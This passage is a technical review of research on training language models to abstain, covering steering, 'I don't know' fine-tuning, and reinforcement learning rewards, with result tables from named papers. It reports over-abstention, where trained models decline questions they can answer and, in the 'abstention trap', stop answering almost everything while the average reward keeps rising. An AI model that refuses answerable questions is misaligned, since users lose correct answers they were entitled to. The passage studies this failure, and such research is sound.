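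A different feature in an earlier Gemma chat model came closer to predicting wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues left out the questions the model had declined and looked for features that separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The best feature had an AUROC of 0.73, close to the 0.76 in the cut-off example. It was also active in ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The model's activations contained some information about its likely errors, but it answered anyway. The researchers didn't steer the model with this feature in that experiment, so its effect on abstention is unknown.

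### Does steering work better than a prompt?

If a model has useful signals that prompting doesn't fully use, acting on them directly should improve its choices. Hasanov and colleagues tried this with a method called Dr. No. They took 5,000 answerable picture questions and made 20,000 unanswerable ones, for example by swapping the picture or removing the correct option. They kept the unanswerable questions that the model declined and the answerable ones that it got right, then looked for features that differed between the two groups.

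The method uses three features associated with abstaining and three associated with answering. While the model processes the prompt, it changes the hidden state h to

h_new = h + gα(v_A − v_C),

where v_A is the sum of the abstention directions, v_C is the sum of the answering directions, and α sets the strength. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the abstention features are already active. This should limit the effect on questions the model ought to answer.

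The table compares steering with the abstention prompt. The scores for UNK-VQA and the mathematics problems are harmonic means of accuracy on answerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, so a score is low if either figure is low. The MM-UPD scores are percentages of pairs. The mathematics results are for Qwen 3.5 2B on problems from AbstentionBench.

| Test | No change | Prompt | Steering | Both |
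|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | 35.2 | 11.5 | 38.7 | 7.6 |
| MM-UPD, correct option missing | 24.6 | 37.7 | 30.2 | 39.5 |
| MM-UPD, options don't suit the question | 37.2 | 50.5 | 45.5 | 55.5 |
| MM-UPD, question doesn't suit the picture | 53.4 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 52.5 |
| Mathematics problems | 71.1 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 65.7 |

Hasanov and colleagues write that steering improved on the prompt in all three parts of MM-UPD, but in their results the prompt did better in two. Steering with random features had almost no effect, with a score of 35.6 on UNK-VQA, so the chosen features influence the model's decisions. But adding 2 to the abstention option's score achieved most of the gain on UNK-VQA without using those features. It gave a harmonic mean of 38.0, although 2 was the best of eight amounts, picked after the results were known.

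The results on mathematics problems are the best evidence that the prompt left useful information unused. With neither steering nor the prompt, the model declined 71.0% of the unanswerable problems. Steering raised this share to 88.2% and lowered accuracy on the answerable problems by 2.1 points, while the prompt raised it only to 82.4% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. This comparison covers only one small model and one wording of the prompt. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the steered model scored slightly lower than the unchanged model (59.9 compared with 61.1).

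Whether steering beats selective answering also depends on the kind of flaw. Steering scored higher than the best confidence estimator when the question didn't suit the picture (57.6 against 54.9), but lower when the correct option was missing (30.2 against 41.3). Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal controls abstention. Steering, like prompting, can make a model abstain more often without giving it the information it needs to abstain on the right questions.

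### Which explanations have causal evidence?

Researchers have shown that certain internal features causally affect abstention, and that adding an "Unknown" option can make models decline logic problems they would otherwise answer correctly. Neither result proves that these mechanisms are why prompts often improve selection so little.

| Explanation | Causal evidence | What remains an inference |
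|---|---|---|
| Prompts mostly move the cut-off | Changing the prompt or the abstention score alters abstention, with nearly the same result on UNK-VQA | That the prompt and the score change work in the same way inside the model |
| Examples convey format and frequency | None that isolates either one | That models copy the frequency and learn little about their own errors |
| Later training left a habit | Adding an option raises abstention, and the response is stronger after fine-tuning in OLMo 3 | How much of the added abstention is habit rather than real uncertainty |
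| Prompts only partly reach internal signals | Changing the features alters abstention | How far an abstention instruction changes those features |

Researchers could study how prompting relates to the internal features by asking a model the same factual questions with and without an abstention instruction and recording its features each time. They would also need to make the model answer every question, to see which abstentions replaced right answers. If the instruction raised the abstention rate but left the features' AUROC and the risk at matched coverage unchanged, that would support the cut-off explanation. If the features predicted errors much better than the model's abstentions did, the model would have information that the prompt didn't get it to use.

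## What does fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples achieve?

Fine-tuning a model on "I don't know" examples can greatly reduce its wrong answers, and the trained model is usually much better than chance at choosing which questions to decline. The main drawback is over-abstention. In one early test, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model declined 84% of the questions it couldn't answer reliably, but also 43% of those it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. Researchers have since tried to reduce over-abstention by choosing training examples more carefully, with modest gains so far.

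### The recipe

The data for abstention fine-tuning depend on what one particular model gets wrong. The recipe has five steps:

1. Collect questions that have reference answers.
2. Have the model answer each question several times, often ten.
3. Compare the responses with the reference answer and calculate the share that are right.
4. If that share reaches a chosen threshold, use a correct answer as the training target. Otherwise, use "I don't know" or a similar phrase.
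5. Fine-tune the model on the questions and their targets.

The table applies the recipe to four questions, with invented scores for a small model.

| Question | Right out of ten | Target at a threshold of 1.0 | Target at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the chemical symbol for tin? | 10 | Sn | Sn |
| Which river runs through Tartu? | 7 | I don't know | Emajõgi |
| Who composed the opera *Rusalka*? | 3 | I don't know | I don't know |
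| In what year was the painter Konrad Mägi born? | 0 | I don't know | I don't know |

The threshold determines how cautious the training makes the model. At a threshold of 1.0, the model learns to decline the Tartu question even though it answers correctly 70% of the time. Under the scoring rule that penalizes errors, declining scores better on average only if the penalty is more than about 2.3 points.

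A few thousand examples can't cover every gap in a model's knowledge, so the training is useful only if it generalizes to other questions. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence from Kang and colleagues that it can. They found that a fine-tuned model's responses to unfamiliar questions resemble the training responses to questions whose answers it didn't know. This is consistent with the experiments on Gemma 2, in which fine-tuning seemed to connect abstention to an existing signal for unknown names.

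### The first versions

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had each model answer every training question once. In their main version, the training target is always the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" if the model got the question right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant follows the recipe above, replacing the answers to unknown questions with one of 16 phrases such as "The answer is unknown".

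They tested this variant on ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions. After training, LLaMA 13B answered 44% of the questions and got 87% of those right. Before training, it had got 42% of all the questions right, but 79% of those it later answered, which implies only about 12% of those it later declined. The questions it declined therefore closely matched the ones it originally got wrong.

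The variant did worse on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. LLaMA 13B answered 43% of them and got 57% of those right, while a copy fine-tuned to answer everything got 43% of all the questions right. A smaller model with 3 billion weights answered only 6% and got 22% of those right, no better than guessing among four options, so it had not learned when to abstain.

*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) built training sets for Llama 2 chat models from 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with ten sampled responses per question. One version follows the recipe, and a second also adds a statement of confidence to the known answers, such as "I'm about 90% confident". A third makes every sampled response a separate training example, with wrong answers replaced by "I don't know". The Tartu question would then contribute seven examples with an answer and three abstentions, preserving information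 about how often the model was right that a single label would lose.

Yang and colleagues found that prompts alone weren't sufficient and that fine-tuning markedly increased what they call honesty. Their honesty score combines two measures. Over-conservativeness is the share of previously correct questions that the trained model declines. Prudence covers the questions that the model neither got right before training nor gets right afterward, and gives the share of them that it declines. The score is

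honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

A model that abstains at random declines the same share of both groups, so it scores 0.5 however often it abstains. A higher score therefore requires better choices about when to abstain, not just more abstention.

### Prompting, supervised training and preference training compared

*Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of using the same kind of data. A question counted as known only if Llama 2 7B Chat answered it correctly ten times out of ten. 45% of the TriviaQA test questions counted as known, as did 25% of those from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. All the training questions came from TriviaQA.

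For preference training, they first fine-tuned the model on half of the data, then built pairs from its responses to the other half, marking "I don't know" as the better response only if the question was unknown. They used these pairs in three ways. Direct preference optimization trains the model directly on the pairs. Best-of-ten sampling uses a separate scoring model, trained on the pairs, to pick the best of ten responses when the fine-tuned model is in use. Reinforcement learning trains the model with the scoring model's output as the reward.

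The truthful rate in the table is the share of questions answered correctly plus the share that were unknown and declined. The last row shows the score a model would get by declining every question.

| Method | Answered correctly, TriviaQA | Unknown and declined, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, TriviaQA | Truthful rate, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
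| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% | 69.9% |
| Direct preference optimization | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% | 66.5% |
| Best of ten | 38.4% | 40.6% | 79.0% | 68.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.9% | 40.6% | 76.5% | 65.2% |
| Declining everything | 0% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 75.4% |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model answered only 6% of the TriviaQA questions incorrectly. But it also declined 43% of the questions it could have answered correctly, and these refusals made up 19% of all the questions. Preference training recovered most of the lost correct answers, but the model then declined fewer of the questions it couldn't answer. Overall, preference training raised the truthful rate by 2 to 4 points on TriviaQA and lowered it by about the same amount on Natural Questions.

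The truthful rate is a poor guide to which method is best. On Natural Questions, a model that declined every question would have a higher truthful rate than every method in the table. The rate also counts an abstention as truthful when the model would have been right nine times out of ten. Cheng and colleagues report that stricter labelling thresholds produce a more truthful model, but a stricter threshold also means that more questions are labelled unknown, so a model scores higher by abstaining on them.

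With the prompt alone, the model declined 92% of questions about invented creatures, and supervised fine-tuning raised this to 98%. Prompting may have worked so well there because every name was unfamiliar. Fine-tuning helped much more on ordinary trivia, where it raised the share of unknown questions the model declined from 54% to 84%.

Cheng and colleagues also trained the Llama model on labels made for two other models, Mistral 7B and Baichuan2 7B. Both sets contained more "I don't know" targets, and coverage fell from 35% to 22% with the Mistral labels and 11% with the Baichuan2 labels. Risk fell only from 17% to 15% and 16%, although it should have fallen sharply if the model had kept its most reliable answers. Training on another model's labels therefore seems to make a model worse at choosing which questions to decline. However, string matching also marks some correct answers as wrong,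 and more caution would not remove all of those errors.

Another version lets an operator adjust the model's caution. Cheng and colleagues combined the data sets produced by different labelling thresholds and put a matching "confidence level" before each question. Changing that number in the prompt then makes the trained model more or less cautious. The models in Moon's experiments, which lacked this training, mostly failed to respond to a stated level.

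### What relabelling prevents

Ordinary fine-tuning often includes facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model from 2023, to test whether this encourages hallucination. They labelled each fact by prompting the model with ten different sets of solved examples and collecting 17 answers with each set. A fact counted as unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong.

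The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it became less accurate on test questions about other facts. A simple equation summarizes the relationship:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the fraction of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the fraction made up of unknown examples it has learned. If half of the training set is unknown examples, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points.

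Gekhman and colleagues then replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". They measured the results when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, and again after the model had fitted all its training data. The last two columns, calculated from the reported figures, show the results per 100 test questions.

| Training data and stopping point | Share answered | Right, among those answered | Right per 100 questions | Wrong per 100 questions |
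|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, early | 100% | 43.0% | 43 | 57 |
| Original answers, late | 100% | 38.8% | 39 | 61 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, early | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36 | 22 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, late | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34 | 21 |

With the original answers, longer training lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 38.8%. With the new targets, accuracy on the answered questions stayed at 61.8%, but the model answered slightly fewer questions, so longer training still led to about two fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

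The abstentions were also better targeted than chance. At the early stopping point, the model trained on relabelled data declined 41 of every 100 questions and gave about 7 fewer correct answers. Declining the same number at random would have lost about 18 correct answers. More than a third of the answers it did give were still wrong, probably because the labelling was lenient. A fact counted as known if the model got it right even once, so the *Rusalka* question in the example would have kept its answer. The experiment covered only one model because labelling the data took more than 15 million responses.

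### Why the labels go wrong

The recipe assumes that a question the model got wrong before training will still be unknown afterward. But fine-tuning can make a model better at using what it learned in pretraining. In the ParaRel experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaMA 13B's accuracy from 42% to 67%, while the "I don't know" labels were based on the mistakes it made before fine-tuning. The model trained on those labels declined 56 of every 100 questions. The ordinarily fine-tuned copy must have answered at least 22 of those 56 correctly, because it got 67 of every 100 right and only 44 were outside the declined group.

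Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, observed a similar shift in Llama 3 8B Instruct after fine-tuning it on the MMLU questions it already answered most accurately and confidently. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the questions where that probability had been below 50%. A rise doesn't necessarily turn a wrong answer into a right one, and some scores picked for being low would rise after almost any change to the model. Still, labels fixed before training can clearly become outdated.

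A single answer is also a noisy test. If the model answered the Tartu and *Rusalka* questions once each, it would have a 70% chance of getting the first right and a 70% chance of getting the second wrong, so the chance that both would get the same labels as from ten answers at a threshold of 0.5 is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) point to lucky guesses and failures caused by an answer's format as sources of error. Gekhman and colleagues found that when labels were based on fewer than ten prompts, the model later answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly, which suggests that those labels were less reliable.

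The training data can also give similar questions opposite labels. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the model correctly places O'Hare International Airport in Chicago, but also places Chicago Rockford International Airport there, when it is in Rockford. The first question is therefore labelled with its answer and the second with "I don't know", although the model's hidden states for the two are very similar. Zhu and colleagues argue that such pairs teach the model to decline questions it can answer, like the first.

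Both labels in that example are correct, however, because the model got one question right and the other wrong. Its hidden states don't separate the two questions well. Removing such pairs makes the training data more consistent but doesn't give the model a way to tell the two airports apart.

### Filtering by certainty and by expected learning

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, tries to remove both outdated and conflicting labels. For each open question, it samples ten answers and measures how many are right and how similar they are. It then runs a trial round of fine-tuning on the questions the model answers best, and measures the answers again. If the model gets an unknown question right at least as often after the trial as before, CRaFT drops the question.

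From what remains, CRaFT keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent ones. The final training starts from the original model. A drawback of selecting inconsistent answers is that the data will tend to leave out questions on which the model makes the same mistake every time. The model therefore gets little training in declining the questions it gets wrong most confidently.

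Zhu and colleagues compare methods with a Truthful Helpfulness Score, which they define geometrically. It simplifies to

score = C − W × (C₀ / W₀),

where C and W are the shares of questions answered correctly and wrongly, and C₀ and W₀ are the same shares for the original model. This is the usual scoring rule with a penalty of C₀/W₀. The original model scores 0, and would still score 0 if it withheld answers at random. In the table, which shows results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the penalty is about 2 points.

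| Method | MMLU, right | MMLU, wrong | MMLU, score | TriviaQA, right | TriviaQA, wrong | TriviaQA, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0 | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0 |
| Abstention prompt | 50.0% | 17.0% | 15.6 | 53.9% | 20.8% | 12.0 |
| Standard recipe | 63.9% | 21.6% | 20.4 | 45.4% | 13.2% | 18.8 |
| CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 34.0 | 43.5% | 10.9% | 21.5 |

CRaFT had the highest score on both tests. Zhu and colleagues present it as a way to reduce over-abstention, but it gave fewer correct answers than the standard recipe in seven of their eight comparisons, which covered two models and four sets of questions. On MMLU, CRaFT gave 12 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and about 11 fewer right ones. That raises the score if the penalty for an error is above roughly 0.9 points, so CRaFT is worthwhile in many settings, but the gain comes from more caution.

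They also cite Cheng and colleagues' results as support, which they describe as a fall in accuracy from 45% to 29% on TriviaQA. The 45% is the share of questions that the original model answered correctly in all ten attempts. Its ordinary accuracy was probably higher, so the true loss may have been larger.

In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2025) instead divide the training into two stages. Their method, US-Tuning, is mainly for questions that come with a supporting text. The first stage trains the model to recognize when it lacks the knowledge to answer, and the second restores its attention to the instructions in the prompt. On their benchmark, widely used models handled only about 60% of the unknown questions correctly. US-Tuning improved Llama 2 7B's handling of such questions by up to 34.7%, but declining more questions of every kind would also raise that figure. The model also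 exceeded GPT-4's overall performance by 4.2%, which is better evidence of a real gain, although GPT-4 had no special training for the task.

### Removing the gray zone

An and colleagues' method, GeoDe, uses a probe to decide which training examples to trust. The probe learns from 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether the model will answer correctly. It reads the model's hidden state x either at the end of the question or at the end of the answer, and its prediction depends on the sign of

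d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖,

where w and b are numbers learned in training. The size of d is the distance from the boundary between the two predictions. Near the boundary lies what An and colleagues call a gray zone, where known and unknown questions overlap. In the tenth of the examples closest to it, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, not much better than chance.

GeoDe discards the three-quarters of examples closest to the boundary and labels the rest using the probe's prediction rather than the model's answer. An and colleagues then measure the trained model with a reliability score, the harmonic mean of how well it keeps its right answers and how well it declines questions the original model got wrong. The table shows the results for Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA.

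| Method or training data | Reliability score |
|---|---|
| Abstention prompt, no training | 63.2 |
| R-Tuning, no filter | 75.0 |
| R-Tuning, only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | 76.2 |
| GeoDe, probe reads the question | 77.6 |
| GeoDe, probe reads the answer | 75.6 |
| Middle quarter of examples, probe reads the question | 74.6 |
| Nearest quarter of examples, probe reads the question | 73.2 |

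Most of the improvement over prompting came from fine-tuning. The best filter added less than 3 points to R-Tuning, and sampling ten answers per question added nearly half as much. The ten-answer filter scored slightly higher than the version of GeoDe that reads the answer, although An and colleagues call the filter inferior to their method. Even fine-tuning on the nearest quarter of the examples, which had the least reliable labels, produced a far better model than prompting did.

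Llama 3 8B Instruct shows the same pattern, scoring 48.8 with the prompt, 74.4 with R-Tuning and 77.1 with the better version of GeoDe. Label noise is therefore a real but limited problem, at least in models of this size and on short factual questions.

The ratio of answers to "I don't know" examples in the training data also affects how often a model abstains. An and colleagues trained models on 20,000 examples each and varied the proportion that kept their answers. A higher proportion increased both right and wrong answers, much as a lower confidence cut-off would. They conclude that abstention fine-tuning can't eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time. In their work on CRaFT, Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" examples for every answer in all their abstention training, so some of the over-abstention they observed may have come from that ratio and not from faulty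 labels.

### When the answer is in a retrieved text

Many systems search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. Research on abstention in such systems, including *Sufficient Context* by Joren and colleagues (2025), usually treats a question as unknown if the retrieved text doesn't contain the answer. An and colleagues instead supplied texts that contained the answer and treated a question as unknown if the original model still got it wrong.

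None of the training used retrieved texts. The last two columns of the table show results per hundred questions, with penalties of 1 and 3 points for each wrong answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Reliability score | Points, penalty of 1 | Points, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 28.8% | – | 42 | −15 |
| Abstention prompt | 58.1% | 17.9% | 57.0 | 40 | 4 |
| R-Tuning | 61.0% | 11.8% | 63.7 | 49 | 26 |
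| Probe labels without a filter, from the question | 67.3% | 13.0% | 61.0 | 54 | 28 |
| Probe labels without a filter, from the answer | 54.8% | 11.9% | 63.2 | 43 | 19 |
| GeoDe, from the question | 51.5% | 9.2% | 61.8 | 42 | 24 |
| GeoDe, from the answer | 55.8% | 9.2% | 69.3 | 47 | 28 |

R-Tuning gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the prompt, so it was better whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The better version of GeoDe cut wrong answers from 28.8% to 9.2%, but it also gave 15 fewer right answers per hundred questions, even though the text contained the answer every time.

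GeoDe has a clearly better reliability score, but it earns more points only when the penalty for an error is above about 3. At a penalty of 1, fine-tuning on the unfiltered probe labels from the question beat GeoDe by 8 points because the model kept many more right answers.

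## What does reinforcement learning add?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own current responses, so it doesn't depend on "I don't know" labels that become outdated as the model changes. In the best-known test, it cut a small model's wrong answers from 54% of the questions to 19% and raised its right answers from 38% to 44%. But the same kind of reward can push a model into declining every question, including those it can answer. The fixes tried so far make this less likely but don't remove its cause.

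### How the reward teaches abstention

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each training question, the model writes a group of G responses, often eight, and a grader gives each one a reward r. The method then calculates an advantage for each response by comparing it with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

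Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A second term, the KL penalty, limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. If the reward is binary, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both responses score −1. Both advantages are then zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. If the reward is ternary, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong answer scores −1. The mean is −0.5, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5, or +1 and −1 after dividing by the standard deviation, and the model becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

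An abstention scores 0, so its advantage before scaling is the number of wrong answers minus the number of right ones, divided by G. This is +0.25 with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, and −0.25 with four right, two wrong and two abstentions. Training therefore encourages abstention when the model's attempts at a question are wrong more often than right, so the break-even point is 50%. The threshold L/(1 + L) is also 50% for a penalty of 1.

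### TruthRL against prompting and fine-tuning

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ternary reward on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. It trained the models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. Another language model judged the answers.

The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers; R-Tuning, which here trained the model to say "I don't know" when all 256 sampled answers were wrong; and RLKF, an earlier preference-training method. The table shows the results for Llama with retrieved documents, averaged over the four sets. Truthfulness is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

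| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% | −16.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | 59% | −17.8 |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 55% | −8.7 |
| RLKF | 37.0% | 35.4% | 27.6% | 49% | 1.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 48% | 4.5 |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% | 25.6 |

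The binary reward produced the most right answers but almost eliminated abstention. Per hundred questions, TruthRL gave about 8 fewer right answers and 29 fewer wrong answers than the binary reward. On CRAG alone, Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.5% with prompting to 19.4% with TruthRL, and its truthfulness score rose from 5.3 to 37.2.

Truthfulness is also what TruthRL's reward maximizes, so the measure favors the method. But TruthRL also compares well with R-Tuning on right and wrong answers alone. Without retrieved documents, Qwen answered 18.6% of the questions correctly after TruthRL, nearly double the 9.8% after R-Tuning, while its wrong answers were only slightly more frequent (12.9% against 11.3%).

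Despite the gains, TruthRL's truthfulness score on MuSiQue, the hardest set, was below zero for both models with and without documents, so declining every question would have scored better.

Wei and colleagues conclude that TruthRL makes a model abstain only when it lacks the knowledge. With TruthRL, Llama declined 24% of the CRAG questions but 84.5% of a difficult subset that almost no method answered correctly, so its abstentions were well targeted. It may still have declined some questions it could have answered, because the difficult subset contained few such questions. The methods also answered different shares of the questions, so these figures can't replace the matched-coverage tests that researchers later ran on TruthRL and UCPO, a related method.

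### Choosing how cautious the model becomes

The reward for abstaining sets the probability of being right above which a model should answer. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and abstaining a, that threshold is (1 + a)/2. Wei and colleagues tried abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Llama's abstention rates on CRAG were 15%, 24% and 34%, respectively.

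They conclude that a neutral reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but the best reward depends on how heavily errors are penalized. Their measure deducts 1 point for an error, which suits a neutral reward. If it deducted 3 points, the model rewarded 0.5 for abstaining would score about 3 points per hundred questions, and the one rewarded 0 would score about −2.

Mohamadi and colleagues, who found that frontier models barely responded to penalties stated in the prompt, also built penalties into training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the scoring rule from the prompt as the reward and trains a separate copy of the model for each penalty.

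Qwen3 1.7B was first trained on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its wrong answers fell to 3% or less. With a penalty of 10, more than 99% of its answers were right. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

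The method also worked on difficult problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. With a penalty of 1, Qwen3.5 4B's wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.3%, while its right answers fell by only about 1 per hundred problems. Raising the penalty to 10 cut wrong answers to 2.8%, but right answers fell by another 25 per hundred. The model lost about seven right answers for each additional error it avoided, which is worthwhile if an error is penalized 10 points but not if it is penalized 1.

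A single model that adjusted to a penalty stated in its prompt would be more convenient. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one on MATH, varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 points over the whole range, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. An operator who wants several levels of caution therefore has to train a separate model for each.

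Abstentions on the same puzzle also varied between attempts. When the puzzle model with a penalty of 1 could retry after abstaining, up to 64 attempts in total, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5% and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About four-fifths of the extra answers were right, so the model had first abstained on many puzzles it could solve with another line of reasoning.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the reward for abstaining on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical questions to which they added an "I don't know" option. They trained two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B.

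| Reward for abstaining | Break-even point | Granite, right | Granite, declined | Qwen, right | Qwen, declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 0% | 60.6% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 78% | 55.7% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 41% |

Neither model abstained at a break-even point of 25%, where a random guess among four options does as well as abstaining. As the reward for abstaining rose, Qwen abstained gradually more, while Granite's abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% and then to 100%. Before training, Granite answered 47% of the questions correctly, below the last two break-even points, and Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, above all four. The test contained only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little, but the difference between the two models is large.

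Granite had the opposite problem on MATH. Before training, it almost never wrote "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and its abstention rate stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it first on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version declined to answer 39% of the problems, but 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 34% for the version that never abstained.

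### How training can end in universal abstention

In a group that contains only wrong answers and abstentions, abstaining has the higher reward, so training on the group makes abstention more likely. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that, at the start of training on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, this was the most common type of group affecting abstention. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, it can also start to abstain on questions it could answer correctly. If every response in a group is an abstention, the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

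With the ternary reward and 64 questions in each training batch, Gao and colleagues' model quickly began abstaining on every question, which they call the "abstention trap". With larger batches, accuracy still dropped early in training, but less severely.

Frequent abstention can be appropriate when a model gets most questions wrong. In *UCPO*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed reward for abstaining. When abstaining earned 0.5 or more, abstention rose to 100% during training. The original model got only 19% of the test problems right on average, so under that reward it should have declined most of them, but the trained model also declined the problems it would usually have solved.

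### Why a model can stop answering questions it knows

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, a paper from August 2026, prove that training can cause exactly this failure under certain conditions. They treat the decision to answer as a gate that opens with probability s. The gate has an internal setting v, and a higher v means a higher s. The push that one question gives to this setting is

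s(1 − s) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where m is the expected score for answering, v₀ is the starting value of v, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The first term in the brackets comes from the reward, and the second pulls the gate back toward its starting point. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and about 0.0001 when it answers 0.01% of the time. The KL penalty is supposed to stop a model from drifting too far, but it loses its force just as the model stops answering.

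The collapse requires three conditions. Abstention must be one of the model's choices during training, answering every question must lose points on average, and the questions must share a limited internal signal, so that training on one question changes whether the model answers others. If the model could learn whether to answer each question independently, it would settle close to the correct threshold.

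One of their simulations uses two kinds of question. The model gets 90% of one kind right and 20% of the other. A correct answer earns 1 point and an error loses 4.5. Answering therefore averages 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45 points on the first kind and 0.2 − 3.6 = −3.4 points on the second. If the two kinds are equally common, answering everything loses about 1.5 points per question. These losses push the shared signal down until the model also stops answering the questions it gets right 90% of the time. The average reward rises toward zero as this happens, so a developer watching it would see steady improvement.

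Dividing by the standard deviation causes a further problem. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one answer, that answer has an advantage of +√7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, however large the penalty is. Training on such a group therefore behaves as if the penalty were 1. With a penalty of 4.5, this lowers the break-even point from the intended 82% to 50%.

#### The collapse in real models

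Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen 2.5 models with short factual questions. The model's first token had to be either a signal that it would answer or a refusal. On 500 questions that the 1.5B model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When the researchers made the model answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right, so training hadn't erased the facts. When they removed the reward signal from the harder questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. All three repeat runs gave the same results.

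The 7B model, trained only once, also collapsed within ten steps. It stayed that way for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the questions. The collapse is not always permanent, but few developers would keep training for that long.

Mohamadi and colleagues' results on logic puzzles fit this account. The model trained without a penalty got 84% right. At that accuracy, answering every puzzle would lose points overall with a penalty of 10 or 20, but not with a penalty of 5 or less. With a penalty of 20, the model collapsed. With a penalty of 10, its abstention rate on the easier puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300.

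Other results show that losing points on average isn't enough to cause a collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided one because its training data, which often included retrieved documents, may have let the model gain points on average by answering. But without documents, the Llama model with the binary reward answered every CRAG question and scored −14.5, and TruthRL still answered 55% of them. If TruthRL's training questions were about as hard as the test questions, some other condition for collapse must have been missing. Perhaps a full language model can adjust its decisions for different questions more independently than the theory assumes.

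The proof doesn't cover an ordinary language model that uses the same weights both to decide whether to answer and to write the answer, although the experiments used such models. Che and colleagues also chose their training questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they didn't test refusals in free text. Their results show that the collapse can happen in real models but don't show that it usually does.

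### Three attempts to prevent the collapse

#### KARL: rewards that depend on the group

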